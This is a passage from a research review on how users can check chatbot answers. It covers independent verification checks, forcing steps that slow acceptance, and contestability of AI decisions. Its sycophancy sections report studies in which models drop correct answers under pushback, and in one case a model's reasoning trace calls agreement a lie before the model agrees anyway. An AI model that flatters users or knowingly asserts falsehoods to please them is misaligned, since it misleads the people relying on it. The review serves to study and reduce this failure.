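The best check depends on why the answer is wrong. The table lists six checks from most to least independent, with estimates of which of three kinds of error each would catch. The order is a judgement based on the reasoning and evidence above, since none of the experiments cited here compares all six.

| Check | The model misread its source | The source is out of date | Many sources repeat the mistake |
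|---|---|---|---|
| Running a test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asking an expert | Usually | Usually | Often |
| Finding a separate source | Usually | If the new source is current | Sometimes |
| Reading the cited page | Yes | Only if the page shows its age | No |
| Asking another model | Often | If it finds a newer page | Rarely |
| Re-asking the same model | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely |

**Running a test** comes first because the result doesn't depend on what anyone has written. Running code shows whether it fails, and multiplying two proposed factors of 8,633 shows whether they are correct. A test can still miss an error if it covers only the easy cases, and many answers, such as a deadline, have no practical test.

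**Asking an expert** gives the user knowledge that may not be online, and an expert may notice that the question itself is wrong. But experts make mistakes and disagree. When physicians judged whether AI answers met medical criteria, they agreed with one another slightly less than GPT-4.1 agreed with them. Agnoli and colleagues confirmed this on a sample of 3,000 judgments. An expert who consults the same chatbot or the same outdated page is less independent than the user supposes. The admissions office is the ideal source for an admissions deadline because it sets the date.

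**Finding a separate source** helps only if that source is independent. Ten websites that copied last year's deadline count as one source. A page written by one language model may also give no independent support to an answer from another. The survey of AI search describes a study in which a detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 cited pages as AI-generated, but this figure is rough because detectors make mistakes.

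**Reading the cited page** takes about a minute and is the most direct way to catch an unsupported claim. People seem to neglect it even when they look things up. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, only 1% of the ordinary web pages participants visited were ones the chatbot had linked to. Reading the cited page is a weaker check than consulting a separate source because it can't reveal an error in the page itself.

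**Asking another model** takes less effort than reading a page, and a disagreement is a good reason to look further. Agreement deserves less weight, especially on questions with a tempting wrong answer. The check is more independent if the second model does its own web search and the user doesn't tell it the first model's answer.

**Re-asking the same model** comes last. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed an experiment that asked GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, graduate-level science questions 50 times each. The model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong. Its overall error rate was 52%, so consistency barely indicated accuracy, though newer models get more of these questions right.

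A better way to re-ask than "Are you sure?" is to put the opposite claim to the model in a new conversation. If the model accepts both "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72", it must be wrong about one of them, and the user can see there is a problem without knowing which. When Gorbett and colleagues used such pairs on written answers, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared. The rest stayed hidden because the models consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

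Another check is to give the model the source and ask it to compare the source with the claim. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems received research papers and said whether these came close to answering a given question. The systems wrongly claimed 26 times that a paper was a near match. The numbers are small, but when the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones, along with 3 of 12 correct ones.

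## Steps that make users think before accepting an answer

Links and warnings do little for a user who accepts an answer without looking at them. A *forcing step*, which researchers call a cognitive forcing function, is a required action or delay that makes users think before they can accept an answer. In the best-known experiment, forcing steps led people to follow wrong advice less often but did not make them more accurate overall. Using them only on doubtful answers makes more sense than using them on every answer, but there is little evidence on how best to identify the doubtful ones.

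### Ways to interrupt a quick decision

The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt doctors who might otherwise settle on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. A chatbot could interrupt the student in several ways before she writes 31 March in her calendar. It could ask for her own guess before showing its answer, because a disagreement might make her curious. It could make her wait 30 seconds, or show the date only if she clicks a button. It could list the last three deadlines and let her infer this one, or ask her to state her reason for accepting the date.

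Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a deadline. Making her guess the date, wait 30 seconds or explain why she accepts the answer gives her no new information about the deadline. Her guess may be no better than the chatbot's answer, she can spend the 30 seconds in another tab, and she may accept the date just because the chatbot gave it. Forcing steps like these can expose an error only if the user is already able to spot it or goes on to check elsewhere. They should therefore help users catch flawed arguments more than outdated facts.

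### The meal experiment

In the founding experiment, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour, making each choice from a list of about ten. A simulated AI offered suggestions and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so participants could spot the omission by comparing the list with the photograph.

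Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing steps. In one design, participants answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. In another, they waited 30 seconds and saw a message saying the AI was processing the image. In the third, they had to click a button to see the suggestion. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and another group had no AI. The table shows the share of cases in which participants picked the right ingredient to remove. The last row is calculated from the other two.

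| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI right (estimated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing steps reduced overreliance on this choice from 64% to 48%, and the three designs did not differ significantly. But when the AI was wrong, people with forcing steps still did much worse than people without AI. For the complete answer, including the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

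Accuracy across all questions barely changed, apparently because people also followed less of the right advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret the results the same way. Based on the figures in the table, forcing steps raise accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lower it by about 5 when the AI is right, so they help overall only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. The loss is a rough estimate based on small differences between averages, but it is a good reason not to expect an overall gain with a very accurate chatbot.

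Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues' broader claim, that the designs people like least protect them best, rests largely on correlations. People who rated trust and preference lower did better when the AI was wrong, but perhaps they gave those ratings because they had noticed its errors.

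### Partial explanations and stated reasons

A partial explanation withholds some of the AI's reasoning so that the user has to fill the gap. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) cite 2025 research on this approach by Sander de Jong and colleagues, and say it reduces overreliance. Partial explanations may still be no better than full ones. A fair test has to compare them with full explanations as well as with none, because any benefit could come from having an explanation at all, not from having to complete it.

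There is less direct evidence about making users justify their decisions. Ghosh and colleagues say the meal experiment showed that people rely less on wrong advice when they have to consider why it might be wrong. But none of the experiment's three forcing steps required this. Participants only had to answer first, wait or click.

### Questions about an AI's plan

People often approve an AI agent's plan before it starts work. A mistake in the plan can affect everything that follows, so this seems a good place for a forcing step. Ghosh and colleagues tested questions about plans with 214 people. Each person reviewed an AI-written plan and the draft based on it for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or restructuring meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant ones.

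Participants rated how ready the plan and draft were, completed their group's step, then rated both again and wrote feedback. Ghosh and colleagues counted feedback as accurate if it identified the planted error or correctly found no problem. The table shows the groups' accuracy rankings, then the estimates from a second analysis that adjusted for participants' traits and the task.

| Group | Required step | People | Rank on accuracy | Adjusted accuracy, as reported |
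|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Click "Proceed" | 60 | 3rd | 52% |
| Assumptions | Identify what the AI had assumed in at least one step of the plan | 45 | 1st | 33% |
| What if | Choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed | 50 | 4th | 58% |
| Both | Answer both sets of questions | 59 | 2nd | 42% |

In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, no forcing step significantly reduced overreliance compared with simply clicking "Proceed", as the control group did. The group given the assumptions questions had the lowest overreliance, but it differed significantly only from the what-if group (p = 0.008). Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the assumptions questions reduced overreliance most effectively.

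The adjusted figures also put the groups in reverse order. The most likely explanation is that the second analysis measured the chance of being wrong instead of the chance of being right. Subtracting each figure from 100% restores the original order, with the assumptions group at 67% and the control group at 48%. The task results are reversed too, with tasks that had planted errors showing lower accuracy in the first analysis and higher accuracy in the second. Until someone resolves this, the adjusted figures are weak evidence either for or against the questions.

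The assumptions group may also have had more help. GPT-4o wrote possible assumptions and a distractor for each step of the plan, and participants could choose from these or write their own. The what-if questions came from a fixed template. Reading a list of assumptions could alert users to a fault that they would have to find themselves if asked a general question, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of thinking each question required.

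People also misjudged which step worked best. They rated the combined questions as more helpful than either set alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance. Total mental workload did not differ significantly between the groups. In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred the assumptions questions and four the what-if questions, which one participant said "interrupted my thought process".

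Participants had already seen the finished draft when the questions appeared, so the results are a poor guide to how users would approve an agent's plan in advance, with no draft to inspect. A forcing step could help most at that point, because some actions, such as sending an email, are hard to undo.

### Prompts that users can ignore

A *critical prompt* is a question or objection shown beside an AI's output to encourage the user to examine it. It interrupts less than a forcing step because the user can ignore it. The reminder to verify in Bo and colleagues' experiment was a simple example. For logic questions, it improved one measure of reliance, but that result needs to be replicated.

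More specific prompts have had mixed results. *Adjust for Trust* describes experiments in which people answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients with help from a simulated AI. Some participants saw one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong, such as another diagnosis that could fit the symptoms. These objections helped more when they appeared only after a participant had reported high trust in the AI than when they appeared with every answer. In one setting, where the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse with constant objections than with none. Srinivasan and Thomason, who ran the experiments, suggest that people may examine objections less closely when they see them every time.

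Prompts can also guide users through a problem before they see the answer. Ghosh and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Kazemitabaar and colleagues compared ways to keep people engaged while learning to program with AI. The most effective method had learners reason through a program's structure step by step before they saw the full code. This is promising for education, where effort is part of the purpose. But being engaged is not the same as being able to reject wrong answers and accept right ones, and someone who just needs working code may not want a lesson.

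### The cost of slowing every answer

A 30-second wait costs about 17 cents of a person's time at $20 an hour. Suppose an AI is wrong 5% of the time and the wait prevents 19% of the resulting errors, as the meal experiment suggests. The wait is then worth its cost only if an error would cost more than about $18. At an error rate of 1%, the threshold is about $88. These figures leave out the harm when users reject correct answers, which could outweigh the benefit even if their time were free.

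Habituation could reduce the benefit further. Someone who has clicked through a box 100 times may no longer read it, so the box only delays them. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models in decision-making, cites findings that forcing steps may make people defer to automation more, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a long-term study of people tuning out computer security warnings. It is unclear how quickly people would start to ignore forcing steps in AI answers. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes and the study of AI plans about an hour, so neither could show what happens after weeks of use.

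Annoyed users may also leave for a faster product, and Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that systems with forcing steps may attract fewer users. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in medicine or law to tolerate these steps more readily than consumers, who "typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands". This is plausible, but it is one expert's opinion. The modest differences in participants' ratings don't show how many customers a company would lose, because participants in a paid experiment can't switch to another chatbot.

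### Who benefits

*Need for cognition* is a psychological measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues divided their participants at the median score and found that steps that forced users to think helped the high scorers more. When the AI was wrong, the share of complete answers that high scorers got right rose from 2% to 11%. The increase among low scorers, from 3% to about 6%, could have been due to chance.

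The gap was smaller for the choice of which ingredient to remove. When the AI was wrong, forcing steps raised accuracy from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers, and both increases were significant. In the ordinary designs, high scorers deferred to the AI's wrong suggestions 77% of the time, compared with 50% for low scorers, who more often made a different mistake. So the group that gained less from forcing steps in this experiment had also deferred to the AI less often.

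Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter steps might suit people who dislike effortful thinking. In the meal experiment, these people did not rate the forcing designs significantly worse than the ordinary ones, while people who enjoy effortful thinking trusted and liked the forcing designs less. A stricter step may still fail if the user doesn't know enough to find the error.

### Interrupting only when it matters

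Buçinca and colleagues recommend using forcing steps only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. The table shows why, using the effects estimated from the meal experiment and a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers. Fifty of the answers are wrong, and a flag marks 100 answers, including 40 of the wrong ones.

| | Step on every answer | Step on flagged answers only |
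|---|---|---|
| Decisions corrected when the AI is wrong | about 10 | about 8 |
| Decisions spoiled when the AI is right | about 48 | 3 |
| Total waiting time at 30 seconds each | 8 hours 20 minutes | 50 minutes |

The selective step keeps most of the benefit and avoids most of the harm because it applies to far fewer right answers, which it could lead users to reject. The effects would differ between tasks, and this flag is better than many current ones.

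A system could trigger these steps based on the model's confidence, the possible harm from an error, or both. The best tests so far used other triggers. In the *Adjust for Trust* experiments, participants rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 after each question. Trust was a reasonable trigger because it predicted participants' errors. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

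People in one group answering science questions had to pause for 10 seconds before their final decision whenever their trust was above 8. The pause reduced overreliance and improved accuracy at those moments. No group paused on every question, so the experiment shows that a selective pause can help, but not that it works better than pausing every time.

The evidence that it matters when to show objections is stronger, because that comparison included a group that saw them every time. Showing objections only when trust was high reduced overreliance at those moments by 10% to 23%, depending on the setting. The groups were small, with 30 people each for science questions and 20 for diagnoses. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which chatbot users rarely do.

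In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) added an extra step based on users' expertise. They gave 100 people 60 multiple-choice questions on four subjects and let them choose whether to see a language model's answer. In the test group, people who had outscored the model on a subject in a short quiz had to click a second button to see its answers on that subject. A message beside the button compared their estimated score with the model's.

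The extra click made people ask for the model's answers less often, with no significant change in accuracy. They also asked less often in biology, where nobody had outscored the model and the extra click never appeared. Seeing that the model was weak in one subject may have made them doubt it in others. Adding a step to some answers can therefore change how people treat the rest.

The quiz was also a crude trigger because it had only five questions on each subject. Someone who would normally get 60% right has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least four of five right, so the quiz could easily have overestimated a person's expertise.

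Neither experiment tested a step triggered by high stakes or by the model's uncertainty. Basing the trigger on a user's trust is also difficult in practice, because few people would rate their trust after every chatbot answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from how participants interacted with the AI, but could not do it accurately. Liu and colleagues suggest watching for behaviour linked to overreliance, such as pasting a whole answer without reviewing it. A chatbot could interrupt users when they copy an answer, but this would also interrupt people who had already checked it in another window.

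## How a model responses to a user's objection

The student can tell the chatbot that 31 March looks wrong, but her objection is useful only if the model considers whether it is right. A model can abandon a correct answer because the user pushed back, or defend a wrong one against a good reason. Research on sycophancy has mostly measured the first failure. Recent tests that measure both suggest that making a model firmer often makes it worse at accepting corrections, unless it can check the answer itself.

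### What an objection tells the model

A student who doubts an admissions date a chatbot gave her could ask "Are you sure?", say that a friend told her 15 March, or say that this year's admissions page gives 15 March. The question alone gives the chatbot no information about the date. The friend's date is weak evidence, because friends can get dates wrong, but it gives the chatbot something specific to look up. The admissions page is strong evidence, so a chatbot that can search should open it and change its answer if the page does give 15 March.

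An objection given without a reason can be a sign of error if the user disputes wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and a user objects to 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, she disputes eight wrong ones and nine right ones, so a disputed answer has a 47% chance of being wrong. That is a good reason to recheck the answer, but not to change it. The model also can't tell how selective she is, and if a user asks "Are you sure?" after every answer, the question doesn't help the model identify which answers are wrong.

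### The two revision rates

Judging how a model handles objections takes two numbers: k, the share of right answers it drops, and r, the share of wrong answers it corrects. If q is the share of answers that were right at first, and the user objects to all of them, then:

**change in accuracy = (1 − q)·r − q·k**

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the user objects to all 100. If the model drops 10% of its right answers and corrects 50% of its wrong ones, it loses nine right answers and gains five, which leaves 86. Accuracy falls even though the model is five times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to drop a right one. According to *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026), objecting to every answer helps only if the initial share of right answers is below r/(r + k), where r is the share of wrong answers corrected and k is the share of right answers dropped. That threshold is 83%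 here.

The result changes when the user objects mainly to wrong answers:

| Answers the user objects to | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| All 100 | 9 | 5 | 86 |
| 8 of the 10 wrong, 9 of the 90 right | 0.9 | 4 | 93.1 |
| Only the 10 wrong | 0 | 5 | 95 |

At these rates, objections help if the user is more than 1.8 times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. If the chatbot were right 99% of the time, that threshold would be about 20 times. It is unknown whether people are that selective, because Biswas and Lin's count of challenges in real conversations did not cover whether the answers were right.

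### One objection without a reason

Early work looked mainly at models abandoning correct answers. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that sycophancy was common across commercial assistants. In the FlipFlop experiment, published as *Are You Sure?* (2023), challenges such as "My teacher told me this answer is wrong" lowered models' accuracy.

Later benchmarks also counted corrections, but their results don't always give both rates. *SycEval*, from 2025, challenged GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics and medical advice. Models moved to a right answer in 43.5% of cases and to a wrong one in 14.7%. These look like shares of all cases, since they add up to the overall rate of 58.2%, so they can't be read as r and k. The wording of *SycEval*'s objections also varied unintentionally. An audit, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), found that only some named a target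 answer, and that naming one raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14 to 50 percentage points.

Lee measured both rates in small open models, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. After each answer, the user objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model then had a limit of either 96 or 1,024 tokens for its reply before giving its final answer.

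| Model and test | Reply | Right at first | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | Short | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | Long | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | Short | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | Long | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | Long | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |
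| OLMo-2 7B, ARC-Challenge | Long | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 points |

When replies were short, the Qwen models' accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly after the objection. When replies were long, the models corrected far more of their errors, while the share of correct answers they abandoned changed much less. A test that cuts replies short can therefore make a model look more sycophantic than it is. OLMo-2's loss could be due to chance, but it fits the break-even rule because the model's initial accuracy was above its threshold of 74.2%.

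These correction rates are probably higher than they would be for open questions. With four options, a model that abandons a wrong answer and picks another at random will be right a third of the time. An open question about a date offers no such short list of alternatives. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, examined 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had already repeated once on short factual questions without options. Asking again over several turns corrected two of them, and asking in a new chat corrected none. When the user supplied the right answer, the model adopted it in 75% to 95% of cases, depending on the wording.

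A plausible wrong answer from the user also turned many of the model's right answers into wrong ones, so that result is less encouraging than it sounds. The model was following the user's answer without assessing whether it was correct. Tran tested older models and asked for brief replies, so lack of room to reason may explain some of the difference from Lee's results.

### Recomputing or just deferring

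Two current models can change their answers equally often for very different reasons. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations with eleven commercial models, with and without the user's objection. Six of the models also worked on arithmetic problems that required tracking two counters through many rounds, so every change of answer was either towards the truth or away from it.

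When users objected, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly recalculated its answer. It showed calculations in 15% of its replies without an objection and in 70% to 91% under four of the six civil objections, and most of the replies with calculations ended with the right answer. Under a mild challenge, it dropped wrong answers about 65 percentage points more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to defer to the user. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, it switched in 98% of the replies where it showed no work, and it dropped right answers more often than wrong ones.

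A model's response also depends on the kind of objection. On moral questions, Huang and Zhang measured only whether the verdict changed. GPT-5 mini moved by 38 points when the user asserted the opposite view but by 5 when the user expressed doubt. Haiku 4.5 moved more in response to doubt (22 points) than to the opposite view (13 points). Across ten models, the rankings for the two kinds of objection were almost unrelated, so a developer can't use a single sycophancy score to predict how a model will handle both.

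An objection with a reason should carry more weight, but only if the reason is good. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models responded to a coherent argument for a wrong option after they had answered correctly. The models dropped between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers, and GPT-5.1 dropped 23.4%. Telling a model that it had written the argument in an earlier session raised the rate by an average of 7 percentage points, although this added nothing to the argument. The experiment did not test the reverse case, in which the argument was right and the model was wrong.

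### Objections that continue

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, tested how models respond when a mistaken user keeps objecting. A language model played the user, who never gave in and made a new one-sentence argument each turn. The conversation ended when the tested model asserted the user's false claim as its own view, or after 25 replies. One set of questions assumed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and the other assumed a stereotype.

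| | False claim, within 5 replies | False claim, within 25 | Stereotype, within 5 replies | Stereotype, within 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false claims include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model did not start with the correct position. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, but even the five-reply results are poor for questions of fact. Because the user was always wrong, the results measure how often models gave in to wrong objections but not how often they accepted correct ones, and a model that ignored every objection would have ranked first.

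*FIGS* (Factual Integrity and Grounded Support; Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) uses more ordinary conversations of five user messages and five replies, with one rule against yielding to pressure and another that requires an update when the user brings new evidence. Eight models broke the first rule in an average of 33% of the sycophancy scenarios. No model ever broke the second, which is encouraging, but the evidence in those scenarios may have been too obvious to test for stubbornness.

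### Why training on approval can produce sycophancy

Training on human preferences usually relies on a second model that learns to score answers by how much raters would like them, and the chatbot then learns to favour answers with high scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when this increases agreement with false beliefs. If training changes the chatbot only slightly, agreement rises when answers that endorse the false belief score higher on average than answers that correct it.

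A small score advantage can have a large effect. Suppose a model endorses a user's false claim in 20% of its replies, and training doubles the weight of those replies relative to the others. Their share rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or 33%. If training multiplies the weight by ten, the share rises to 71%. This can happen even if raters don't prefer falsehoods, as long as they like agreement in cases where they can't tell, or don't check, that the user is wrong. The three researchers propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the score. The penalty would be just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising, so it would not remove any that the model had before this stage of training.

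A desire for approval may explain only part of sycophancy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 questions with a wrong answer attached. The models followed that answer more often when it came from an apparently reliable source than when it was the user's own belief. They also followed the user about as often when told that only a private grader would see the reply. On this view, learning from the conversation is a useful ability, and sycophancy is a failure of it in which models give the user's word too much weight. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) adds that later training changes how firmly a model holds its answers far more than how strongly a claim moves it.

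Tang and colleagues found contrary evidence. Among models whose reasoning traces they could read, 50% to 89% of the analysed replies in which the model gave in still had the correct position in the trace. In one such reply, DeepSeek V4 Pro's trace identified agreement as a lie, and the model then agreed. Traces are an incomplete record, but these replies are hard to explain as honest changes of mind. Both accounts may well be right about different cases.

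### Does training against it make models stubborn?

Training a model to resist users' mistaken objections often makes it worse at correcting its own wrong answers, at least in small models. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to keep a right answer when the user insisted on a wrong one. They then tested whether the models would still correct a wrong answer after reading a reference note that supported the right one.

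The training reduced yielding on all four question sets for three of the models. In nine of these 12 cases, the model also responded less to at least one of the note's two versions, one neutral and one in the user's voice. Some of the losses were small, but on a fact-checking set Llama-3.1-8B yielded 33 percentage points less often and corrected its errors about 50 points less often. The training did not reduce yielding at all for the fourth model, Qwen3-8B.

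Training on both goals together worked better, but it still failed to improve both in seven of 16 cases. An earlier study, *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), reports that training models only to resist persuasion made them over-correct, while training on a balance of good and bad persuasion consistently improved both. The choice of examples probably matters a lot. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) pairs a plain question with a version in which the user says they like a wrong answer, and trains the model to respond to both the same way. These pairs teach the model to ignore a user's preference, but not how to respond to evidence, because they contain none.

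The same trade-off appears in larger models without special training. In experiments by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates rose to 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were right, so Opus 5 rejected many corrections it should have accepted. Instructions not to be sycophantic lowered both rates.

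Making a model firmer can also make it colder. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed models to prioritise accuracy, GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy failures fell from 27.4% to 3.1% of scenarios. But in conversations that tested whether it acknowledged what the user had shared, its failures rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. An instruction that also asked for warmth reduced sycophancy failures to 8.2% without making the model colder, though the researchers had tuned that instruction on their own scoring rules.

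### What a good reply contains

Suppose the student objects that a friend told her 15 March. A good reply would go through five steps:

| Step | The chatbot's reply to the student |
|---|---|
| Restate the objection as a question | "Is this year's deadline 15 March or 31 March?" |
| Identify the disputed claim | "My date comes from an admissions page, so it is right only if that page is current." |
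| Re-examine the evidence | "The page is from last year. I have now found this year's." |
| Revise or hold the answer, with a reason | "This year's page gives 15 March, so my first answer was wrong." |
| Say what would settle the matter | "The admissions office sets the date and can confirm it." |

If this year's page had given 31 March, the chatbot would keep its answer and cite the page as the reason. Some of the studies cited here test parts of this sequence, but none tests all of it.

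*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) gives indirect support for restating a user's objection as a question. In the study, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned a user's statement into a question before responding. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the models not to be sycophantic. However, the statements opened the conversation rather than disputing an earlier answer. They also concerned debatable topics, so the study measured tone and agreement rather than accuracy.

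There is no direct test here of the second step, finding the disputed claim. Editable argument graphs do something similar by letting the user challenge one reason at a time. Finding the disputed claim should matter most in long answers, where "that's wrong" could refer to any of a dozen claims.

Re-examining the answer is the response with the best evidence, but the results show that it has to bring in something new. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open models under pressure from other models instead of users. Among five instructions that asked for an immediate answer, including one to decide on the merits, those that helped models keep more right answers also made them accept fewer corrections. Working through the problem first improved both on subjects such as mathematics, where the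 model could derive the answer. Models kept 77.9% of their right answers on these subjects instead of 70.7%, and accepted 72.5% of corrections instead of 62.9%. It made no clear difference on subjects that depend on recall. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) likewise found that general instructions to reflect and then revise did not reliably help.

A deadline is a matter of recall, so the chatbot has to look it up. In Tran's tests, a retrieved sentence that contained the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of persistent errors, while one without it corrected at most 16% and could lead models to abandon right answers. It may also help if the chatbot compares its answer with the user's side by side. Kim and Khashabi, in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models were more likely to endorse a user's counterargument when it came as a follow-up than when they judged both positions at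 once.

A model seems to hold to an answer more firmly when it has given a reason for it, whether or not the answer is right. When Huang and Zhang put a full, correct derivation into Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer, objections raised the rate at which it dropped that answer by only 4 to 6 points, compared with 17 to 32 points when the earlier answer gave just the result. A derivation with a planted mistake also made the model less likely to drop a wrong answer when the user expressed doubt, and the benefit for right answers was uncertain on a fresh set of problems. The reason is therefore more useful to the user than to the model, because the user can check it.

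The last step is also untested, but it may be the most useful when the others fail. If a chatbot wrongly insists on 31 March but adds that the admissions office sets the date, the student still knows where to check.

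## Appeals and review by a person

When a chatbot won't correct a wrong answer, the user may need a person who can. The admissions office can settle the student's question, but nobody has to review what a chatbot told her. Legal rights to an explanation or review mostly cover decisions that institutions make about people. Even for those decisions, an appeal can fail because the reviewer defers to the AI or the institution delays. Chatbot companies could still adopt parts of the appeals process, such as replying to error reports.

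### From a therapist's score to a design framework

*Designing contestability* (Hirsch, Merced and colleagues, 2017) proposed contestability as a design principle for systems that evaluate people. Its example was a tool that automatically assessed psychotherapists and helped train them. A wrong score could damage a therapist's career, so therapists needed a way to dispute it.

Two years later, Almada's *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019) applied the idea to data protection law, which already gave people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions. Almada noted that this right might not cover decisions that AI shapes but does not make alone. People might also lack the information to use it, and the person who intervened might be biased. Almada therefore argued that developers should plan for disputes at every stage of a system's life instead of adding an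 appeal at the end.

*Shaping Our Tools*, by Mulligan and colleagues, is about professionals such as doctors who use software to support their decisions, while *Designing for Contestation*, by Lyons and colleagues (2021), focuses on the people a decision affects. A chatbot user can overrule the system, as a doctor can, but often lacks the doctor's expertise.

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) combines this research into a framework with five features. The table shows how each might work at a university that screens applications with AI.

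| Feature | Who uses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Developers | A second system checks each rejection and sends disagreements to a person |
| Interactive control | Staff, and sometimes applicants | An admissions officer overrides a score |
| Explanations | Applicants, and sometimes staff | A letter gives the reasons for a rejection and the rules behind it |
| Requests for human review | Applicants and groups acting for them | An applicant asks a person to reconsider |
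| Tools for scrutiny | Applicants and outside groups | The university publishes the system's error rates |

The framework also lists six practices for developers, from assessing possible harms in advance to accepting outside oversight. Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge that it rests on a few academic papers and that many of its proposals are untested. For example, the second system in the first row may repeat the first one's errors, as language models often do.

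### How much should contestability cover?

Alfrink and colleagues want people to be able to intervene throughout a system's life, including while developers are still choosing its data and goals. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability more narrowly, as giving a person information she can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. They count having the decision reviewed or corrected as forms of revocation.

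Developers need statistics and expertise to show that a model is reliable and fair enough to use on everyone, while a rejected applicant has to find an error in one decision. Knowing the model's average accuracy won't help her much if it recorded the wrong grade for her.

Evidence from actual disputes supports the broader view. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 43 disputes and found that they often began with one harmful decision and grew to include the system's design or the institution's practices. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for instance, an algorithm treated dual and foreign nationality as risk factors, and correcting one family's case would have left that rule in place.

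The narrow definition is more useful for deciding what to show one person, but it doesn't deal with errors that affect many people. If the student gets the chatbot to correct the deadline in her conversation, it may still tell the next applicant that the deadline is 31 March.

Huang and Grote also distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn a decision, and their definition requires only the first. This is a sensible standard for chatbots too, since even the friend's date would then be enough to trigger a review.

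### Contesting a decision or changing your circumstances

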